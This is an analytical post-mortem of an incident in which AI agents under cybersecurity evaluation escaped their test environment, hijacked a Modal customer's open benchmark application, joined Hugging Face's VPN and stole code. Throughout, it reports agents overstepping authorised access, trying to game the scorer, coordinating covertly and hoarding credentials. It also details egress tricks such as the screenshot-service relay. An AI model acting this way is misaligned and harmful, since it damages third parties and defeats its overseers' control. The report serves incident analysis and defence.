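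The connection to Hugging Face's private network was probably more useful to the agents. Agents had found a key for the company's VPN among its stored secrets on the evening of 11 July. To use it, they needed a computer that could install the VPN software and hold a connection open, and the customer's container could do both. They enrolled the container in the VPN at 22:59 on 12 July, which got them past the network-level protections around Hugging Face's source code. Less than two hours later they were downloading the code through the VPN. OpenAI names four repositories in its entry on the downloads, probably the same four private repositories it counts for the whole attack. If so, all four thefts depended on the VPN connection.

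OpenAI gives less support for the application's role in the original break-in. It calls the application a "launchpad" for reading files and running code at Hugging Face, but its step-by-step account of the rigged datasets on 11 July does not mention the application. The logs Hugging Face recovered are better evidence for that part of the attack.

All of this is OpenAI's account of its own failure. Because the account is embarrassing, OpenAI had little reason to invent the details, though it could have left others out. OpenAI does not say whether the findings CrowdStrike helped validate included those on Modal.

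### Why a computer that could run code was valuable

Taking over the application changed what the agents could do on the internet. They did not need it to get online, because they had reached the internet through Artifactory more than a day earlier.

Swarm traces inferred, from material the agents left in public, that their first internet access only let them fetch pages. A browser fetches a page with a GET request, which asks a website for something at a given address. Logging in, uploading a file or submitting a form usually requires another type of request, which carries data to the site. With GET requests alone, an agent could read Hugging Face's public pages but not upload a dataset.

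The researchers say only that the access "seems" to have been this limited, but OpenAI's explanation supports them. In a statement that METR quotes, OpenAI writes that Artifactory was "too limited" for some of the agents' work.

The agents found a way around the limit that used two ordinary web services. One was a testing service for developers, httpbun, which can turn text in a web address into a page. The other was a screenshot service, mShots, which opens a page in its own browser and returns a picture of it. As Swarm traces and OpenAI describe it, the method had four steps:

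1. The agent writes a small program and encodes it in a very long httpbun address.
2. It fetches an mShots address that asks for a screenshot of that page.
3. The mShots browser opens the page and runs the program, which sends requests to other websites and writes their replies on the page.
4. The agent receives the screenshot and reads the replies from the image.

This was slow and awkward because the program had to fit into a web address and the answer came back as a picture, which the agent had to turn back into text. For longer programs, the agents used their chains of shortened links. Swarm traces counts almost a million links in all.

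The application made the same work much easier. According to OpenAI's statement, the application could run scripts, send authenticated requests of any type and return the results. An agent could therefore write an ordinary program, send it to the application and read the output as text.

The application also had a different network address from OpenAI's servers. METR reports that on 10 July Hugging Face turned some agents away as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. OpenAI confirms that the application was useful when direct access to Hugging Face "was blocked", and that agents used it to test stolen Hugging Face tokens, transfer files and make authenticated requests to the site.

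The agents still used other routes after they could run code in the application. According to OpenAI's table, they started using the screenshot method on a large scale at 08:46 on 9 July, 16 minutes after they first ran code in the application. They also still needed Artifactory to send instructions to the application from inside OpenAI's test environment. METR found about 18.8 million entries in the message board's part of Artifactory that were not messages. From a sample, it concluded that most came from attempts to reach web addresses or exchange data with outside computers, and that some may have been commands to the application.

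OpenAI does not explain how the agents delivered their first program if they could only fetch pages. They may have used an early form of the screenshot method, or the application may have accepted code in a web address.

### How METR and Redwood Research investigated

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, whom METR describes as a contractor in its copy of the report. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and received more data on each visit.

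For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. One of the search terms was the staging point on Modal, so this sample over-represented agents that had used or discussed the application. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied the 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's location. Together, the two sets came to about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The investigators also recovered about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files from the board itself.

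To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They traced 93 to the exact action and another six to an agent, but could not trace the last one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board that week. That makes the transcripts much better evidence than the logs recovered from the application, because nobody knows how much of those logs is missing.

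Nobody could read that much text in six days, so the investigators gave most of the work to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These reviewing agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. METR checked samples by hand but writes that it often had to defer to the reviewing agents.

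METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR writes that the report marks every removal that was important to its conclusions. OpenAI also limited METR to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so many apparent quotations in the report are paraphrases. METR acknowledges that it was wary of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced its decisions about the text.

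The investigators did not check OpenAI's report. They had not seen it before publication, and confirming its claims was outside the agreed scope. They took some technical details of the attack from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines and relied mainly on OpenAI's statement to explain why the application was useful, so agreement between the two reports about the application is weaker evidence than it looks.

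Because the investigation did not cover the extent of the security damage, this applies especially to METR's footnote that the takeover did not compromise Modal's infrastructure.

### How the agents shared the application

METR's main finding about this step is that the agents came to share the application. Agents on the message board built and maintained shared tools for reaching the internet through it. The board made sharing easy because the application was open to anyone, so an agent that had read the address and instructions could use it without an account or permission.

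About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], arrived. An earlier agent with the same task gave it a file of notes. While reasoning about the notes, PHASEONE[big] mentioned that other agents were already exploring the Modal sandbox. It later sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. METR sorted these into six groups, one of which, general infrastructure, included work on the application. METR does not say how many assignments concerned the application alone.

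The agents coordinated loosely, with no manager that had power over them, and they followed assignments voluntarily. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it thinks this training carried over to the unofficial board.

Agents also posted about the VPN on the board. One agent congratulated another on the "ModalTailnetJOIN" and added that it had root on Modal too. A tailnet is a private network built with Tailscale, a VPN product. Another agent wrote that it had seen the news and offered to help. The two messages appear to carry the times 22:35 and 22:31, but no date. If they are from 12 July, agents had joined the network about half an hour before the enrolment that OpenAI records at 22:59. That would fit Hatagale's account, in which the agents had to enrol new containers repeatedly.

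At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all of the most important coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face. METR does not know why, but suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs. The forged-token download, the VPN connection and the theft of source code all came later. The much smaller group that remained could still do serious damage with the credentials and tools the others had left behind.

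One agent discovered that the application had access to email credentials, and it considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent, 38148C, objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get information or access, and the first agent dropped the idea. Agent 38148C had itself found the Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and developed the first rigged dataset, so it evidently objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a computer.

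METR does not say whose email credentials they were. If they belonged to the customer, the takeover exposed the customer's private information as well as its computing power.

METR also writes that Hugging Face contacted Modal on 13 July to have the agents locked out of the application. Modal has not given this date itself. If it is right, Modal knew of the intrusion about two weeks before Bubna's statement to Reuters, though it may not have known that OpenAI's agents were responsible. METR does not name its source, which was probably OpenAI or Hugging Face, since the agents' transcripts would not normally record a conversation between two companies.

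The investigators write that they did not look in detail at how the agents built their internet access. They also had their AI assistants search every transcript for other targets that agents had hacked on the way to Hugging Face. The investigators read the results quickly and noticed no major targets apart from OpenAI. Either they did not count the Modal customer's application as major or the search missed it.

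### What the agents were trying to achieve

OpenAI and METR give different reasons for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI writes in its August report that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an earlier article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also describes the models as looking for the benchmark's answers. METR thinks most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Leech and Fraser (2026), in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, agree with METR and list the search for answers as a common misunderstanding of the incident.

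The strongest evidence for METR's view is that the agents could already produce the correct flags. ExploitGym computes each flag from details of the task and a secret value, called a seed, using a standard formula called HMAC. Within an hour of the board's first message, an agent suggested that the test was using the default seed. Another agent later captured a real flag and found it matched the calculated one. From then on, agents could work out the flag for any task, even an impossible one.

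The agents had calculated the flags but did not submit them straight away. They had read the ExploitGym paper, expected a second AI to check how they had got the flags, and wanted to find out how to pass that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the calculated flags, without attacking Hugging Face.

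OpenAI's own figures also favour METR's explanation. Ninety-three per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had ever solved, so there was probably no solution to steal for many of them.

METR also had its AI assistants read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack between about 08:00 and 09:00 on 11 July, the busiest hour for joining. An agent could have several motives:

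| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the assistants had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR did not have time to check these labels closely and warns that the two motives are hard to separate. A record of a successful attempt could show an agent both how to solve the task and what the scorer had accepted.

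Nearly all the agents in the sample showed some interest in the scorer, but most also wanted solutions or records, so OpenAI's explanation has some support but is incomplete. The private CyberGym file that agents downloaded through the application fits either motive, because OpenAI does not describe its contents.

Leech and Fraser go further and describe the agents in the third row of the table as "power-seeking". That term is too strong, since an agent can seek a password or a server only to complete its task. But METR did find agents collecting access with no specific use in mind, in case it helped the other agents.

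The figures concern agents that joined the attack on 11 July, two days after agents took over the application. Nobody has published a similar analysis of why agents took it over, but the reason was probably more practical. METR writes that they first used it for online research and only later for the attack on Hugging Face. PHASEONE[big], in reasoning about the notes it received, also described the Modal sandbox as unrelated to the software that controlled the test, according to METR's paraphrase. The paraphrase is ambiguous, but it suggests that the agents knew early that the application was not part of ExploitGym.

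## What reporters added, and where the accounts disagree

Reporters named Modal and CyberGym, the two names the companies had at first left out. They published no logs or code from the application, so they added little about what the agents did inside it. Where accounts still disagree, it is mostly because they come from organisations that worked from different records.

### How the step became public

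OpenAI's announcement of 21 July did not mention an outside application. OpenAI said its models had combined weaknesses in its own research environment and in Hugging Face's servers, as if they had gone straight from one to the other. Six days later Hugging Face published its timeline, to which OpenAI had contributed. Hugging Face originally wrote, in wording that Willison copied, that the agent had abused a sandbox for evaluating code "hosted on a third-party provider's infrastructure". Hugging Face did not name the provider.

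Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026) named Modal Labs on 28 July, citing Bubna, an executive at the company, and two other people familiar with the matter. The identification was reliable from the start, because an executive has little reason to invent a link between his own company and a hacking scandal.

The evidence for a link to CyberGym was weaker at first because it came from one unnamed person. Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* reported that the agent had reached the application while trying to complete ExploitGym. Axios presented this as a sign that the agent was still pursuing its task after the escape. That may be right, but the source's description would also fit an agent that was only looking for a computer with internet access.

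Bloomberg, whose article Claims Journal carried, then asked Jingxuan He of Berkeley whose application it was, but he did not know. In a longer Bloomberg interview, carried by The Star as *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm*, he said that models had cheated on ExploitGym before, but only within the sandbox and the code repositories they had been given. This time they went into another company's systems. He also said that whoever set up the application had clearly not secured it properly, since anyone on the internet could reach it. His criticism relies only on the endpoint being open, and he did not claim to have examined the application.

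Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face revised its account on 29 July. The revision made clear that the service belonged to a customer. In the version Schneier quotes, "a user of a third-party infrastructure provider" hosted it.

Hugging Face also softened an overstated claim about what the agents took. In the timeline as Axios quoted it, they accessed "challenge solutions stored in five datasets". In Schneier's later copy, the datasets' names and files only "suggest a connection" to such challenges and solutions. Dubach dates a correction to 30 July, so Hugging Face may have edited the page more than once.

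OpenAI confirmed both names in its report of 26 August, which described a CyberGym application hosted on Modal. OpenAI had the agents' own commands and messages, so the link to CyberGym no longer depends on an unnamed source. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted that the agents had also used an account at another service, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI had already called that service "Organization 1" in a talk at the Black Hat security conference; Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the talk to 5 August.

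Nobody appears to have publicly identified the Modal customer by early December 2026. OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR describe it only as a customer or user.

### Whether the agents broke into an account

On 28 July OpenAI wrote that its models had used publicly exposed credentials on "four accounts on four services" during the attack, not counting Hugging Face. Reporters writing about Modal that day also used the word "account". Axios had "second account" in its headline, and Bloomberg wrote of a "customer account" on Modal.

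Someone who controls a customer's account with a cloud provider can usually start new programs, change the settings of existing ones and run up the customer's bill. Nobody has published evidence that the agents could do this at Modal. The detailed reports all describe them running code inside one application.

OpenAI has not published a list of the four accounts, so the matches below are inferences from its July description of them and what it wrote in August.

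| OpenAI's description in July | Likely match in August | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One account used as an outbound relay and staging path | The customer's application on Modal | OpenAI calls the application an "outbound relay" in August, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Modal was one of the four services |
| One account used for data storage | The user account at Organization 1 | Agents kept API responses, credentials and attack files there |
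| Two accounts that agents only read | None | OpenAI describes no other outside accounts in enough detail |

METR may have seen the names of the other two services. It left out some of the search terms that OpenAI used to find transcripts, because they mentioned services that nobody had yet publicly linked to the incident. METR does not say whether these were the services OpenAI counted.

If the match with Modal is right, OpenAI's July description was misleading, because the agents did not need a credential to run code in the application. The CyberGym API key is one possible explanation for the mistake, and OpenAI's categories are another. In July, OpenAI distinguished between break-ins to a whole platform, break-ins to an account, and the use of public tools such as text-sharing sites. One customer's hijacked application does not fit any of these well, so OpenAI may have chosen the closest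 category.

Reuters' source may also have been wrong that Modal was one of the four. OpenAI's August report gives some support for this, because it discusses the exposed credential for Organization 1 and then introduces the Modal application with the words "In addition". But if so, the agents had another account that served as a relay and staging point, and OpenAI left it out of a detailed report. That seems less likely than a loose description in July.

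Either way, the agents took over an application at Modal, and "account" overstates what is known.

### How much of the attack depended on the application

Hugging Face calls the application the base "for the entire campaign". In its August report, OpenAI gives more weight to Organization 1. It calls the user account there the "most notable instance" of access to a third party other than Hugging Face, and discusses that account before the application.

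Organization 1 runs a platform where developers store software packages and container images, the files used to start containers. On the evening of 9 July, agents found a user's credentials for the platform in a public archive of pasted text, and they uploaded their first image 45 minutes later. They used the account until 13 July to store stolen credentials and material for attacks on Hugging Face and OpenAI.

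In one of the attacks on OpenAI, agents uploaded a fake test image to the account at Organization 1, then sent Artifactory a specially written request that made it fetch the image and store it under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. A test machine that later requested the trusted image could have received the fake one and run it, which would have given an agent control of the program it was supposed to attack. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did so.

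On 13 July agents used the account to attack Artifactory again. They uploaded a malicious package for the Ruby programming language and had Artifactory fetch it. A flaw in how Artifactory processed such packages let them run their own code and steal the key it used to sign administrator tokens. They could then make themselves administrators.

OpenAI therefore had its own reasons to find Organization 1 notable. The account had also helped OpenAI discover what its agents had done. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from the account and contacted Hugging Face, which had found the same account in its own investigation. None of this shows that the application mattered less to the attack on Hugging Face.

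The accounts conflict more directly on how the agents sent their traffic out. Hugging Face calls the application the agents' "egress base", whereas OpenAI calls the flaws in Artifactory their "principal egress path" to the internet. Both can be right, because the agents used Artifactory to send commands to the application, which then contacted Hugging Face.

But some of the attack bypassed the application. In one case, an agent took a stolen Hugging Face token from the message board and used the screenshot method to request data from a production server. It recovered working cloud-storage credentials from the returned image.

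Hugging Face's view of the application's importance partly reflects where it got its evidence, because the timeline started from logs on this computer. Those logs show in great detail what passed through the application, but an investigator who starts with them may miss activity that bypassed it. Hugging Face's own server logs could correct for this, since they should include requests from anywhere. However, the summary Schneier quotes does not give the number of hostile requests from other addresses or mention the account at Organization 1.

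OpenAI's evidence is biased in the other direction. Almost everything its agents did online from inside the test environment began with Artifactory, so Artifactory was bound to look central.

METR's description is more modest than Hugging Face's and probably closer to the truth. METR calls the application a more convenient way to reach the internet than Artifactory. It also found that the agents' hacking at first mainly targeted Artifactory and shared infrastructure such as the application. They turned to Hugging Face on 11 July and were back to attacking Artifactory by 13 July.

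The application was probably the agents' main outside base for the attack on Hugging Face, especially after they connected it to the company's private network. Calling it the base for the entire campaign overstates its role, because the agents also attacked OpenAI's systems and had other ways to reach Hugging Face.

### One agent or many

Reuters wrote of an "out-of-control agent", Bubna of "the rogue agent" and Hugging Face of "the agent", all in the singular. OpenAI had already referred to "a combination of OpenAI models" in its first announcement, but the number of copies running became clear to the public only in August, when METR published its count of about 700 attackers among the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of the internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

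People outside OpenAI understandably used the singular, because they could not tell from the commands how many agents had written them. Hugging Face's first disclosure had called the attacker an "autonomous AI agent system", which could mean one program or many.

OpenAI and METR seem to disagree about whether a single agent carried out the main chain of attacks on Hugging Face. OpenAI's summary of the research model's role attributes the chain to "an instance of this model", meaning one running copy. METR names different agents for the two most important steps. Agent 38148C developed the dataset that made a server reveal its files, and JAN183411 was the first to run commands on a server. METR found that each name on the board usually belonged to one agent, so its version is more convincing, unless OpenAI was using "instance" loosely.

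The number of agents that used the application is still unknown. OpenAI mentions only one or two at a time, but many more probably used the shared tools that METR describes. The figure of 700 counts every agent that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, whether or not it used the application.

### Whether the dates agree

OpenAI dates the agents' first internet access to 00:06 UTC on 8 July, and Hugging Face's recovered actions begin more than 26 hours later, at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. The two events can look closer together because it was still the evening of 8 July in the United States at the time of the first recovered action, so an American could correctly give that date for it.

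The gap exists because one event is an agent reaching a website through Artifactory, and the other is the earliest action that Hugging Face could recover, mainly from the application's logs.

Willison dates the start of the attack to "Thursday 8th" July, but that Thursday was the 9th. Reuters says Hugging Face published its timeline on Tuesday 28 July, but Axios and Forlini say Monday 27 July, which is probably right.

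OpenAI and METR also seem to disagree about when the message board began. OpenAI lists the first message at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, and METR says an agent set up the main board at 23:00. Someone may have converted a time wrongly, since the gap of about seven hours matches the difference between California time and UTC in July. Alternatively, OpenAI's time may be when the agent created its first directory, because METR writes that the agent posted its first message seven hours after finding it could create directories in Artifactory.

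The takeover of the application is harder to date. In Hugging Face's account, the first root command there comes about four and a half hours before OpenAI's first entry for running code, and seven and a half hours before OpenAI's first confirmed root access. A mistake in converting from New York or California time would shift a time by four or seven hours, respectively. Either correction would still leave about half an hour unexplained, and neither company has reported such a mistake.

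The recipe that agents had already shared on the message board supports Hugging Face's earlier time, but notes described in METR's report fit OpenAI's time of 08:30 better. The agent PHASEONE[big] introduced itself on the board at 08:29 and then received notes that described other agents as still exploring the application, not controlling it. Another message, whose time METR gives separately, suggests that the board's timestamps are in UTC. However, the agent that wrote the notes may not have known what the others had already done.

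The agents probably had root by about 04:00. The log entry is better evidence than the notes because it records a command that ran as root, although its exact time depends on the clock of a computer that the agents controlled.

The accounts agree much better about the end of the break-in, which Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR all place on 13 July.

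## Which controls would have stopped it, and whose job they were

Requiring a login would probably have kept the agents out of the customer's application, and blocking the application's outgoing connections would have made it nearly useless to them. Modal offered both controls before the attack, and the customer evidently used neither. The customer may not have had to do anything unusual to leave the application open. Modal says that exposing a Sandbox to unauthenticated traffic is "never the default", which is true of the Sandbox itself, but customers can put another Modal product in front of a Sandbox, and that product accepts unauthenticated traffic by default.

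### What Modal leaves open by default

That product is the Web Function. A developer adds one line above a piece of Python code, and Modal gives the code an address on the public internet. Modal's *Web Functions* calls this the easiest way to put a function online. Modal's *Proxy Tokens*, a guide to restricting access, describes Web Functions as "publicly available by default". Modal's *Networking and security* says a Sandbox cannot accept incoming connections until the customer changes its settings.

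| Product | Who can connect by default | How the customer changes this |
|---|---|---|
| Web Function | Anyone with the address | `requires_proxy_auth=True` makes Modal reject requests that lack a token |
| Server, launched on 23 June 2026 | Only callers with a token | `unauthenticated=True` opens it to everyone |
| Sandbox | Nobody on the internet | Listing a port opens it at a public address; a connect token admits only callers who hold one |

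The token for a Web Function or Server consists of an ID and a secret, which the caller sends with each request. Modal checks both before passing the request on, so the customer does not have to write login code.

The guides are undated, but the features they cover show roughly when they were written. The current guide to Sandbox networking covers virtual machines, introduced on 28 September, but not the network controls introduced on 1 December. An earlier version of Modal's *Networking and security* covers the address allowlist introduced on 18 May but not the domain allowlist introduced on 9 June. Both versions give the same default for incoming connections. Modal's *Proxy Auth Tokens*, an earlier guide to tokens, also describes Web Functions as public unless the customer protects them. It does not mention Servers, so it probably predates 23 June. Both defaults were therefore almost certainly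 in force when the agents arrived on 9 July.

The customer could have built the application in at least two ways. In the first, a Web Function receives each submission and starts a Sandbox to run it. The Sandbox itself is closed to outside connections, but anyone can send code to it through the Web Function if the customer leaves a setting unchanged. In the second, the customer runs a web server inside a Sandbox and opens a port, a numbered channel for network traffic. Modal's statement implies that the customer must deliberately add a line of code to open the port.

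The evidence slightly favours a Web Function. At first, the agents could run only one command per submission, and each environment seems to have started from scratch, as it would if a program outside the Sandbox created a new Sandbox for each submission. Bubna's statement, as Willison copied it, also refers to the customer's "sandboxes" in the plural. But a Server or some other program could have created the Sandboxes too. If the customer did use a Web Function, "never the default" is misleading, because the part of the application that faced the internet was open by default.

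A Web Function might also explain how the agents delivered their first program when they could only fetch web pages. By default, the simplest type takes its input from the web address. An agent could have put a short program in the address, then fetched that address like any other page.

In a tutorial, Modal warns developers that it is "not always a good idea" to make functions public, and gives the example of a function that costs more to run than to call. Managers of a Modal workspace, the account a team shares, can also block unauthenticated addresses, and any attempt to deploy one then fails. The earlier guide to tokens does not mention this control, so Modal may have added it after the attack.

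Modal is much more permissive about outgoing traffic. By default, a Sandbox can connect to any public address. The customer can block all outgoing connections or limit them to certain ranges of network addresses or certain domain names.

This default is common among companies that sell similar products. E2B's *Internet access* describes it for E2B's sandboxes, and Vercel wrote that its sandboxes had unrestricted internet access unless the customer limited it. Programs often need to download software packages, and a sandbox that blocked downloads would frustrate many developers. But Daytona, another competitor, automatically applies network limits that depend on the customer's tier, according to its *Network Limits (Firewall)*.

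### Which step each control would have blocked

Modal recommended four controls in its note on the incident. The table shows whether each control would have stopped each of four steps the agents took, assuming they had already completed the earlier steps. Without that assumption, a control that kept the agents out would also count as stopping everything that followed.

| Control | Entry | Root in the container | Relaying traffic | Fetching files |
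|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Blocked, unless the agents had a valid key | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Address allowlist | Blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Outbound limits | Not blocked | Not blocked | Blocked, except to permitted sites | Blocked, except from permitted sites |
| Treating input as untrusted | Not blocked, because the application was meant to run visitors' code | Probably blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |

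**Authentication** would have been the simplest way to keep the agents out. With a Web Function, the customer would have needed only to change one setting and give each legitimate user a token. The main reason it might have failed is the CyberGym API key in OpenAI's timeline. The key's purpose is unclear, but if the customer had also used it as a login, the agents could have logged in with it. They also found working credentials for Hugging Face and Organization 1 in public places that week, so a carelessly stored token might not have stopped them for long.

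**An address allowlist** would have blocked the agents even if they had a key. Their requests came from OpenAI's servers or from public services such as the screenshot tool, and a research team would have had little reason to admit either. However, this control is harder to switch on than Modal's advice suggests. The setting Modal introduced on 18 May covers incoming connections to a Sandbox, and it does not work on unencrypted ports. For a Web Function, Modal's guide shows developers how to read a visitor's network address, but they must write the check themselves.

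**Outbound limits** would have blocked most of what the agents used the Sandbox for, though not their access to it. Without outgoing connections, they could still have compiled and run programs there, but they could not have sent requests to Hugging Face, downloaded the private CyberGym file or joined the company's VPN from it.

The application's design affects how easily the customer could have done this. Modal does not allow open ports on a Sandbox with a complete network block, so a web server inside the Sandbox would have needed an allowlist. A Web Function could instead have started a fully blocked Sandbox for each submission and collected the output through Modal's tools.

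An allowlist of domains would have protected less than a complete block. When a program opens an encrypted connection, it first names the site it is connecting to, and Modal checks that name against the list. Modal does not decrypt the rest, so it cannot distinguish downloads from uploads. If the customer had permitted Hugging Face's domain to fetch benchmark files, the agents could have used the same permission to upload a rigged dataset.

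**Treating input as untrusted** would have had a narrower benefit, because the customer had already put visitors' code in a Sandbox. The customer could still have run that code under an account with few privileges and stopped visitors from inserting instructions into a submission's description. Those changes would have closed both routes to root that Hatagale describes. But an ordinary account can usually make outgoing connections, so the agents could have relayed requests without root, though they might have had more trouble installing the VPN software.

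None of these controls would have been certain to protect Hugging Face. The agents could already send requests to other websites through the screenshot service, and they could have looked for another open machine. An outbound limit would probably have mattered most on 13 July, when the agents stole source code through the VPN, because a screenshot service could not have held the VPN connection open.

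### Why a public benchmark cannot adopt them all

A private research team could use all four controls with little trouble. A public benchmark service has a harder choice, because two of the controls restrict who can use the service.

An address allowlist requires the operator to know in advance where requests will come from. Researchers often run agents on rented cloud machines whose addresses change, and a public service is meant to accept users the operator doesn't know. Allowing a large cloud company's whole address range would also admit all of that company's other customers.

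Authentication is more practical, since the operator could give a free key to anyone who registers. The operator could then limit each user's submissions and cancel the key of anyone who abused the service. But this would not keep out every agent. A benchmark like CyberGym lets the agent submit its own attempts, so the agent, or a program acting for it, needs the key. If the agent can read the key, it can also pass it on.

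Some services also have good reasons not to require one particular kind of login. Atlassian, which makes software for teams, leaves certain web addresses on its developer platform unauthenticated because outside services prove their identity in different ways, and many could not send an Atlassian token without changing their own software. The same reasoning could apply to Modal's Web Functions, but customers would then need to write their own check for any service that runs code.

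Treating input as untrusted is difficult for a different reason. The customer could have removed the path for running arbitrary code, which the original CyberGym does not need, so that visitors could send only an input file for a program the operator had chosen. But every program in CyberGym has a known security flaw, and models in ExploitGym sometimes used such flaws to take control of programs. A CyberGym operator should therefore expect some visitors to run their own code eventually, even if the server accepts only files.

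That makes outbound limits the most useful control for a public benchmark, and they would have almost no effect on its users. The grader needs only the two versions of a program and the visitor's input, which can all be in the container before the test starts, so it doesn't have to contact other companies while the program runs. An operator who has to download something during setup can start a Sandbox with broad access and narrow it before the risky part begins, as Modal's current guide describes. The UK AI Security Institute's private network is a stricter form of the same control.

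Outbound limits can also block functions they should allow. Pingoru's *Modal incident* (2026) records that in April Modal applied address allowlists too aggressively and blocked some of its own Sandbox functions, including tunnels and connection tokens. The fault took 23 hours to resolve. A benchmark operator could probably tolerate an occasional day of downtime, but a business that depended on Sandboxes might not.

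### Whose job the controls were

Cloud companies usually divide security between themselves and their customers under a shared-responsibility model. The provider protects the buildings, machines and network, along with the software that keeps customers apart. The customer protects what it puts on the provider's systems, including its code and passwords, and decides who can connect. Google Cloud, for example, takes responsibility for securing the infrastructure and platform of its Deep Learning VM product and gives customers tools to protect their data, code and models.

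Modal's current division of responsibilities between itself and its customers fits the incident closely. On its security page, Modal makes customers responsible for deciding "which endpoints you expose and how they are authenticated". It also tells them to limit untrusted code's outgoing traffic, computing resources and running time, and to keep passwords away from that code. Modal's own duties include providing isolation and monitoring the platform.

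Modal's security page may not have listed these duties in July. In an older version, Modal mainly asked customers to back up their data, plan for outages and protect the data with encryption and access controls. That version does not mention exposed endpoints or untrusted code. It probably dates from before 9 June, because it describes saved copies of a Sandbox's files as permanent, a default that Modal changed that day. The current version mentions Servers, so it dates from after their launch on 23 June. Modal could have rewritten the page shortly before the attack or in the months after it, so the current wording is weak evidence of what the customer had agreed to.

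#### The customer

The customer still had the most direct control over the application. The customer chose to run strangers' programs at a public address, let them run as root and let them contact any address on the internet. It could have seen the danger without foreseeing an escaped AI agent, because any criminal who found the public address could have used the application to attack other people. The customer may also have left its own email credentials where visitors' code could reach them.

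The customer may have changed very few settings. If it used a Web Function, Modal's defaults made the address public and left outgoing traffic unrestricted. It may also have been a student or a small research group with no security staff, although nobody knows. Either circumstance would make the mistake easier to understand, but anyone who lets strangers run code still has to check what that code can do, whatever the defaults are.

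#### Modal

Modal appears to have kept its customers isolated from one another, which they cannot do for themselves. The case against it concerns its defaults. Modal sells Sandboxes for running code that customers do not trust, yet lets that code contact any public address unless the customer restricts it. In June it launched Servers, which require a token by default, so it evidently considered this practical for a new product, but it left Web Functions public by default.

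Modal could reply that a sudden change would break websites and services that customers had deliberately made public. On its older security page, it had also promised never to access customers' source code or the inputs and outputs of their functions, and to look at logs only with permission. It could hardly keep that promise and also read customers' programs to find ones that ran code for strangers.

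Modal can tell that a program's address lacks a token check without reading the program, since it can now refuse to deploy such an address. It could warn customers when they deploy one, which would take little effort. Some warnings would be false alarms, because Modal would not know whether the customer had written its own login. The warning would be more useful for a program that also starts Sandboxes with unrestricted outgoing traffic. Modal could introduce both the warning and safer defaults for new applications without breaking old ones.

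Modal's responsibility for noticing the attack is harder to settle. Under its current security page, Modal is responsible for monitoring the platform and customers for monitoring their applications. Neither duty clearly covers an application that works normally for its owner while attacking another company. Hugging Face, the victim, had no part in this arrangement.

The customer may also have had few logs to check. Modal keeps an application's logs for one day on its cheapest plan and for 30 days on the next plan up. On the cheapest plan, the logs of the takeover would have been gone by 13 July, the day METR says Hugging Face contacted Modal.

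#### OpenAI

The shared-responsibility model divides work between a provider and its customer, so it does not cover OpenAI, whose agents were the attackers. OpenAI still bears the largest share of responsibility, because it built the agents, removed safeguards to measure their hacking ability and was the only party that could have stopped all of them at once.

It also had warnings. In its August report, OpenAI describes several signs in the weeks before the attack:

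- On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but those on call advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July, staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. They took it offline and deployed fixes over that day and the next.
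- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

OpenAI relied on Artifactory again soon after the agents had taken it over, even though Artifactory separated them from the internet and the test measured whether models could find ways through software defences. OpenAI can fairly say that it had repaired the weaknesses it knew about and that the agents then found a new one. It also needed to switch off some safeguards, since the test would reveal little about a model's hacking ability if the model refused to hack, but neither point explains why it used Artifactory again so soon. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

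Better monitoring might not have protected the Modal customer. OpenAI writes that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents had root access in the customer's application about two days before that breach. An alert 25 hours ahead, for example, would have come after the agents took over the application, but in time to stop most of what followed.

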